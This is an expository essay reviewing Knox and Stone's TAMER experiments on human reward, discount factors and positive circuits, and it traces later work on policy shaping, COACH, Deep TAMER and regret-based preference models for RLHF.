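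Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, taught a simulated robot frog to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. Each person first steered the robot to the water, then practised training it, and then trained it until it had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer to an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they removed unusable logs and people who had given hardly any feedback, 42 trainers remained.

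Success fell as γ rose. The group sizes and p-values that Knox and Stone report imply that the robot reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between 0 and 0.9 is significant (p = 0.0325), and the difference between 0 and 1 is very large (p = 0.0006).

The pattern of reward also fits the explanation. Robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any robot in the same group that did reach it, which would be odd without positive circuits.

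Trainers did adapt. All ten at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most trainers at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at 0.9 wrote that the robot barely responded to the reward key: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." So people can at least partly overcome the positive bias when the agent responds poorly to positive reward.

That was rarely enough to remove the loops. Knox and Stone searched the 42 finished reward models and found a positive circuit in 35 of them, or 83.3%. (The 86.6% in the journal article's summary is a misprint.) Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still left a positive circuit in the model.

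Making all human reward negative, like a coded reward of −1 per step, would eliminate every positive circuit. Knox and Stone rejected this because an agent that receives only negative reward will end the episode as quickly as it can. That is fine if every ending is a goal, but if some are failures, the trainer needs a way to tell the agent.

### Turning the goal into a new start

Their alternative was to make the task continuing, as in the last row of the table. There is a general reason to expect this to work. Suppose a generous trainer adds a positive constant *c* to every reward. In a continuing task, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In an episodic task, it adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return of a run of *n* steps, which is larger for longer runs, so the agent has an incentive to delay finishing.

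Knox and Stone repeated the grid-world test with one change: from the agent's point of view, reaching the water was now a move back to the starting cell. After filtering, 107 trainers remained. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water all five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The groups below γ = 1 did not differ significantly from one another. The weak result at γ = 1 was unsurprising because undiscounted sums make little sense in a task that never ends. Praise was no longer associated with failure, and at discount factors up to 0.9 the more successful robots had received more positive reward.

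The comparison with the episodic test is indirect, because Knox and Stone ran the two tests at different times with different people. The change between tests cannot affect a robot with γ = 0, so comparing the two groups at that setting helps show whether one had better trainers. The second group did somewhat worse than the first, though not significantly, so better trainers are unlikely to explain the success at γ = 0.99. That success was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted agent with live human reward.

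The choice between a myopic robot and a far-sighted one may seem not to matter if both reach the water, so Knox and Stone tested what the successful robots had learned beyond the route. The robots might have learned nothing more, because many trainers said they rewarded the moves they would have made themselves and punished the rest, which gives a robot information about the route but not about the goal.

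In one test they started each robot from each of ten cells that were not on the best route, some of which it might never have visited, and gave it 100 steps to reach the water. Robots trained at higher discount factors reached it more often, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 succeeded from all ten cells. In the other test they put an obstacle on the best route, two cells short of the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with only one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

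I would put more weight on the second test.

The robots in the first test may have explored the ten cells to different degrees during training, which could account for part of the difference. In the other test, the obstacle blocked the route that the trainers had taught, and a robot that had learned only that route knew no other way to the goal. Still, more than half of the robots at γ = 0.99 failed the obstacle test, so they had learned only part of what they needed to know about the goal.

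### When the agent cannot update every state

VI-TAMER can look far ahead because it updates all 30 cells dozens of times per step. That is impossible in a large task, and most algorithms mainly update states near the agent's current one. Knox and Stone built a version that does this, aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating 40-step paths from the agent's current state. They compared the two with γ = 0.99 in the continuing task.

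The robots with local updates did much worse. They took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and significantly fewer of them reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). They also made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubted that this mattered much, since even four times as many updates would have deepened the search by less than one step.

They again blamed the positive bias. All the value estimates start at 0. Praise raises the values of the cells around the robot, while distant cells stay at 0 because the planner has not reached them. Familiar cells therefore look better than unfamiliar ones, so the robot stays where it is, and the trainer has no chance to reward the moves near the water that would lead it onward. Maps of the learned values support this account, showing that many cells far from the robot's past positions had never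 been updated.

For complex tasks, Knox and Stone ruled out an obvious remedy in 2013, which was to start with high estimates so that unfamiliar cells look attractive. Their reason was that a robot that explores everything ignores its trainer for a long time and tires her out. By 2015 they thought that mildly optimistic or realistic estimates might work, but they had not tried them.

With local updates, making the grid-world task continuing did not significantly improve overall success. It helped more in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone reran the 19 frozen reward models with the hilltop leading back to the start. The continuing version did better at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. But performance fell steadily above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The best result, at 0.7, was 8.4 steps better than the result at 0, not a significant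 difference.

In the failure-state study, the grid also had a pit, which was closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER again succeeded far more often in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001). In the episodic version, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365), probably because a worse planner is less likely to find the positive circuits.

### What Knox and Stone recommended

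In 2012, when they had only the episodic results, Knox and Stone suspected that γ = 0 would be best for common episodic tasks. They added that if γ = 0 proved ideal for learning from people, the term "human reward" might have to be dropped, because the signal would not be reward in the reinforcement learning sense. Knox returned to that doubt a decade later, in work on human preferences.

The later experiments led Knox and Stone to a less sweeping recommendation. They advised that if a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or experience the task as continuing. They recommended myopic learning for applications at the time, because any complex application would probably have to use local updates. They recommended that researchers pursue far-sighted learning, as the more promising way to build agents that learn what a task is for.

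These results all come from two small tasks and one way of giving reward, with two keys worth +1 and −1. Knox and Stone warned that changing the interface, instructions, algorithm or task might produce qualitatively different results.

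## Objections, extensions and Knox's later work, 2013–2026

In 2012, Knox and Stone wondered whether "reward" was the right word for what trainers give. Other researchers soon treated the same key presses as labels, messages, or comments on how the agent had been behaving. They built algorithms on these interpretations and tested them against TAMER or methods derived from it.

### Labels and messages

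TAMER turns "that's right" into a number, and someone has to choose the number. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoided the choice by treating each signal as a label that marks the last action as right or wrong. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with probability C. Let Δ(a) be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action *a* in some state, and let D be the sum of Δ over the other actions. The probability that *a* is the best action is then proportional to

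C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^D.

Suppose C is 0.8 and the corridor robot has two "right" labels for going right and none for going left. Going right scores 0.8² = 0.64 and going left scores 0.2² = 0.04, so their probabilities of being the best action are 94% and 6%. The robot multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has learned from coded reward.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. On their scale, 0 means no improvement over learning without a teacher. With perfect feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Action biasing, the best of the other methods, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher responded to half the actions and was right 80% of the time, action biasing scored higher in Pac-Man (0.25 to 0.13) and Advise scored higher in Frogger (0.22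 to 0.09). Advise was also easier to set up. It worked about as well when the researchers enlarged Frogger, while the other methods needed new settings to have any effect.

However, the teacher was a program rather than a person. It had access to the best action in every state and made mistakes at a fixed rate, as Advise assumes.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) studied when human trainers gave no feedback, which TAMER discards. Of 227 trainers, 125 usually rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, 93 usually responded to both, six mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, and three rarely responded at all.

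Silence from a trainer in the largest group is evidence that the action was wrong. Suppose she misjudges 10% of actions, and stays silent after 10% of the actions she thinks are right and 90% of those she thinks are wrong. Silence then follows 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones. The SABL algorithm makes this calculation when it is given the trainer's habits, and a second version, I-SABL, also estimates those habits.

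In the first of two studies, people taught an animated dog to run towards rats that appeared from twelve directions. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% with a learner that skips silence, as TAMER does, and 19% with one that counts silence as zero, as Cobot did. In the second study, with people from dog-training forums, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. This comparison is the better evidence about silence, because the two algorithms differ only in whether they estimate the trainer's habits. The dog's actions had no effect on which rat came next, so neither study tests learning over long sequences.

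The counts also suggest another explanation for the positive bias that Knox and Stone found. A trainer who praises good actions and ignores bad ones will give mostly positive reward even if she disapproves of half of the agent's actions.

### Feedback that depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER, Advise and SABL assume that a trainer's response to an action does not depend on the agent's current policy. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) and found it false.

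Researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones, but they had scripted everything the dog did. In its first two runs, the dog walked straight through the green cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. In the third run, every dog took the detour. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The mean rating for the first step of the third run was 9.8 among workers who had earlier seen the dog cross the green cells, −18.3 among those who had earlier seen it take the detour and −10.8 among those who had earlier seen it take the best route.

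The first group differed significantly from the other two, although all three were rating the same action in the same state. No fixed function H(s, a) can produce both praise and blame for that action. The study covers only one step of one task, and the researchers had told workers in advance how good their dog was, which may have strengthened the effect. But the assumption is general, so a clear counterexample seriously weakens it.

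MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here Q^π is the return from taking action *a* and then following the current policy π, and V^π is the return from following π throughout. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. When the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1, and the trainer praises it. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, the middle action's advantage is about 2 − 3 = −1, and the trainer criticizes it. The best action's advantage falls to 0 as the agent learns to take it, which fits trainers who stop responding once they are satisfied.

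The COACH algorithm changes the policy directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely, blame makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum.

Knox and Stone had already accepted that trainers' standards rise, and had given recent signals more weight so that Ĥ could adapt. This helps when a trainer gradually asks for more, but not when praise fades because the agent is doing well, since TAMER lowers its estimate of an action's worth when praise weakens.

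MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier total that it lowered the predicted reward for staying below that for driving.

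They also compared the two algorithms on five behaviours. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, because it forgot earlier lessons while learning new ones. One of the researchers did all the training and used the strategies COACH was designed for. COACH also had a special reward that applied to actions far back in the robot's history, which TAMER lacked. The comparison therefore shows that TAMER can forget what it has learned, but not how often this would happen with ordinary trainers.

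### TAMER on a robot and in a video game

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes using TAMER to teach Nexi, a wheeled social robot, to respond to an object that the trainer moved around the room. Knox, the only trainer, gave rewards of +1 and −1 with a presentation remote. He taught five behaviours, including approaching the object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away from it. The first took 27.3 minutes of active training, and the others took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each. Nexi was the first robot to learn purely from human reward given at the trainer's discretion.

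Nearly all the failed sessions went wrong because Knox and the robot were responding to different events. Nexi took time to start moving after it chose an action, so a reward could go to the wrong choice. The motion-capture cameras also sometimes lost the object, and Nexi then acted on the object's last known position while Knox judged what he could see. The team lengthened the actions and added an alarm for when the cameras lost the object. TAMER's credit assignment allows for a trainer's reaction time, but it cannot detect when the trainer has seen something different from what the agent recorded.

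*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear reward model with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from screen images. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes to play the Atari game Bowling. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER, tested with five trainers, learned nothing useful from the same images. Leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time reached between 35 and 70 points out of 270 after days of training on the game's score.

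Deep TAMER also dropped the extra weight on recent feedback. It stored every signal, about 1,000 per session, and repeatedly learned from random samples, so an early judgment could count as much as a late one. If trainers' standards shift, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, this should cause problems, but 15 minutes of one game may be too short to reveal them.

In the same year, Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which popularized the approach that developers later used for ChatGPT. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The system learns a reward function from their choices, and the agent learns from that function. Warnell and colleagues pointed out that the agent took around 10 million steps in a simulator while people gave their answers, compared with a few thousand for Deep TAMER.

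Comparing clips removes the problem of reaction time, since nobody has to press a key while the agent moves. It should also reduce the effect of shifting standards, because a trainer who has become harder to please will judge both clips more harshly and may still choose the same one.

### Reward functions for self-driving cars

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Knox, by then a research associate professor at UT Austin, describes his dissertation as having pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The description is fair for learning a model of people's judgments and acting on it, though not for learning from comparisons. He dates his current alignment work, however, to a later job on autonomous driving, where he began to ask how a car could know what people want from its driving.

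In the statement, Knox also says AI risk concerns him because he expects AI to have an immense impact, both good and bad, and fears the consequences of misalignment as systems gain capability and agency. He adds that most computer scientists make convenient assumptions about people without questioning them, and that algorithms built on those assumptions can produce misaligned AI.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight checks for faults in a reward function and applied them to 19 published papers on driving. Most of the reward functions failed the first three checks. In thirteen of the papers, the reward function rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of results. One reward function penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. According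 to Knox's statement, published reward functions rank a car that crashes 4,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager above one that stays safely parked.

The dissertation distinguished what an agent maximizes from what its trainer wants, and the driving paper examines the same gap when an engineer writes the reward. Knox and colleagues advise engineers to reward outcomes rather than behaviour, whereas TAMER's trainers mostly reward behaviour. The advice is still consistent with TAMER because a myopic agent never adds up its rewards, so it cannot sacrifice the goal to collect more of them.

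One of the eight checks guards against tuning a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves well. UT Austin lists a 2023 paper on this practice by Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The perils of trial-and-error reward design*. According to its subtitle, the practice goes wrong through overfitting and invalid task specifications. Human trainers also work by trial and error. In the grid world, some switched to punishment when they saw that praise was not working.

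### What people judge when they compare clips

To learn a reward function from comparisons, an algorithm needs a rule that connects a person's choices to the rewards she has in mind. Nearly everyone used the same rule, based on the sum of the rewards within a clip, known as its partial return. If Σr(σ) is the partial return of clip σ, then

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a probability.

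Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people judge decisions as well as what happens within the clip. They proposed a rule based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret(σ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)).

V\* is the best return available from a state, and Q\* is the return from taking an action and behaving as well as possible afterwards.

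Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination, so V\* is −5. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other it drives two steps away.

| | Partial return | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps closer | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the usual rule predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret rule predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

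Knox and colleagues tested the regret and partial return rules on 1,812 choices by 50 people, after teaching them the rewards of a delivery game. The regret rule predicted the choices better, with an average error of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing scores 0.69. It gave a typical choice a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for partial return, so both rules left most of the variation unexplained. The regret rule's advantage was clearer when learning from few choices. With large sets of choices, both rules led to near-optimal driving, although the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial return rule.

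They also proved that partial return can leave the goal of a task undetermined. Adding 1 or 2 points to every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so it doesn't change any prediction. But it can change the van's best behavior from arriving quickly to never arriving. Knox and Stone had encountered the same problem in episodic tasks when trainers were generous with reward.

The regret rule assumes that people can recognize a good decision, taking its later consequences into account, which is much the same as TAMER's first claim about trainers. The 2022 paper cites none of the TAMER papers, so this continuity is an inference, but the ideas are close enough that it seems safe. The rule also resembles the proposal of MacGlashan and colleagues, but it compares an action with the best one available rather than with the agent's usual behaviour.

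### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people choose by regret, what has an algorithm learned when it assumes partial return? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, showed that it has learned an approximation of the optimal advantage,

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

The optimal advantage function is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. An agent that has this function needs no further learning and can take the action with the highest value. TAMER chooses actions the same way, using Ĥ.

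Most systems treat the learned function as a reward and maximize its sum over time. This does no harm if the function is exactly A\*, and the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best. But when the function only approximates A\*, its errors can create positive circuits like those generous trainers created.

Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations with artificial preferences. In 75 of them, the agent that summed the function performed differently from the one that just took the highest value, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of those. They reduced the problem by including zero-reward steps after the end of the task in the clips used for learning. This resembles the dissertation's continuing tasks, although there the agent went back to the start.

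They then applied the argument to language models. Developers who fine-tuned ChatGPT and similar systems treated each reply as a separate decision, equivalent to using a discount factor of 0, and gave no reason for ignoring the rest of the conversation. If the learned function is an advantage, no reason is needed, because each score already accounts for later consequences. Knox and Stone had justified TAMER's myopia in the same way. The argument also offers an answer to the doubt they raised in 2012: what people provide may be closer to an advantage than to a reward. The 2023 paper does not mention that doubt or cite the dissertation.

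### Teaching people to fit the algorithm

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of looking for a better rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in the delivery game, aiming to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want.

Showing people each clip's regret or partial return shifted their choices significantly towards the rule based on that quantity. This was only a proof of concept, since in practice nobody knows the reward function in advance. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people per group, also shifted their choices towards the matching rule. In a follow-up experiment, separate groups of ten learned the calculation in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game. Training in partial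 return still had an effect, but training in regret did not, perhaps because the calculation tired people. The researchers also tried changing only the question in the original game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return, while asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret.

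A closer fit to the rule did not always produce better reward functions. People who learned partial return and judged clips in the same game followed the rule more closely than untrained people did, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their choices.

In the dissertation, Knox had also studied how a researcher could change the feedback people give, using an agent that misbehaved to get their attention. In this later work, the researchers openly teach people what the algorithm assumes, which fits Knox's earlier preference for telling trainers the truth.

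Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies by Treiman and colleagues that are relevant to Knox's experiment with teachers and critics. In those studies, people often changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Knox's experiment had found no difference between its two groups, but it used Tetris, a game in which people have little reason to teach anything except good play.
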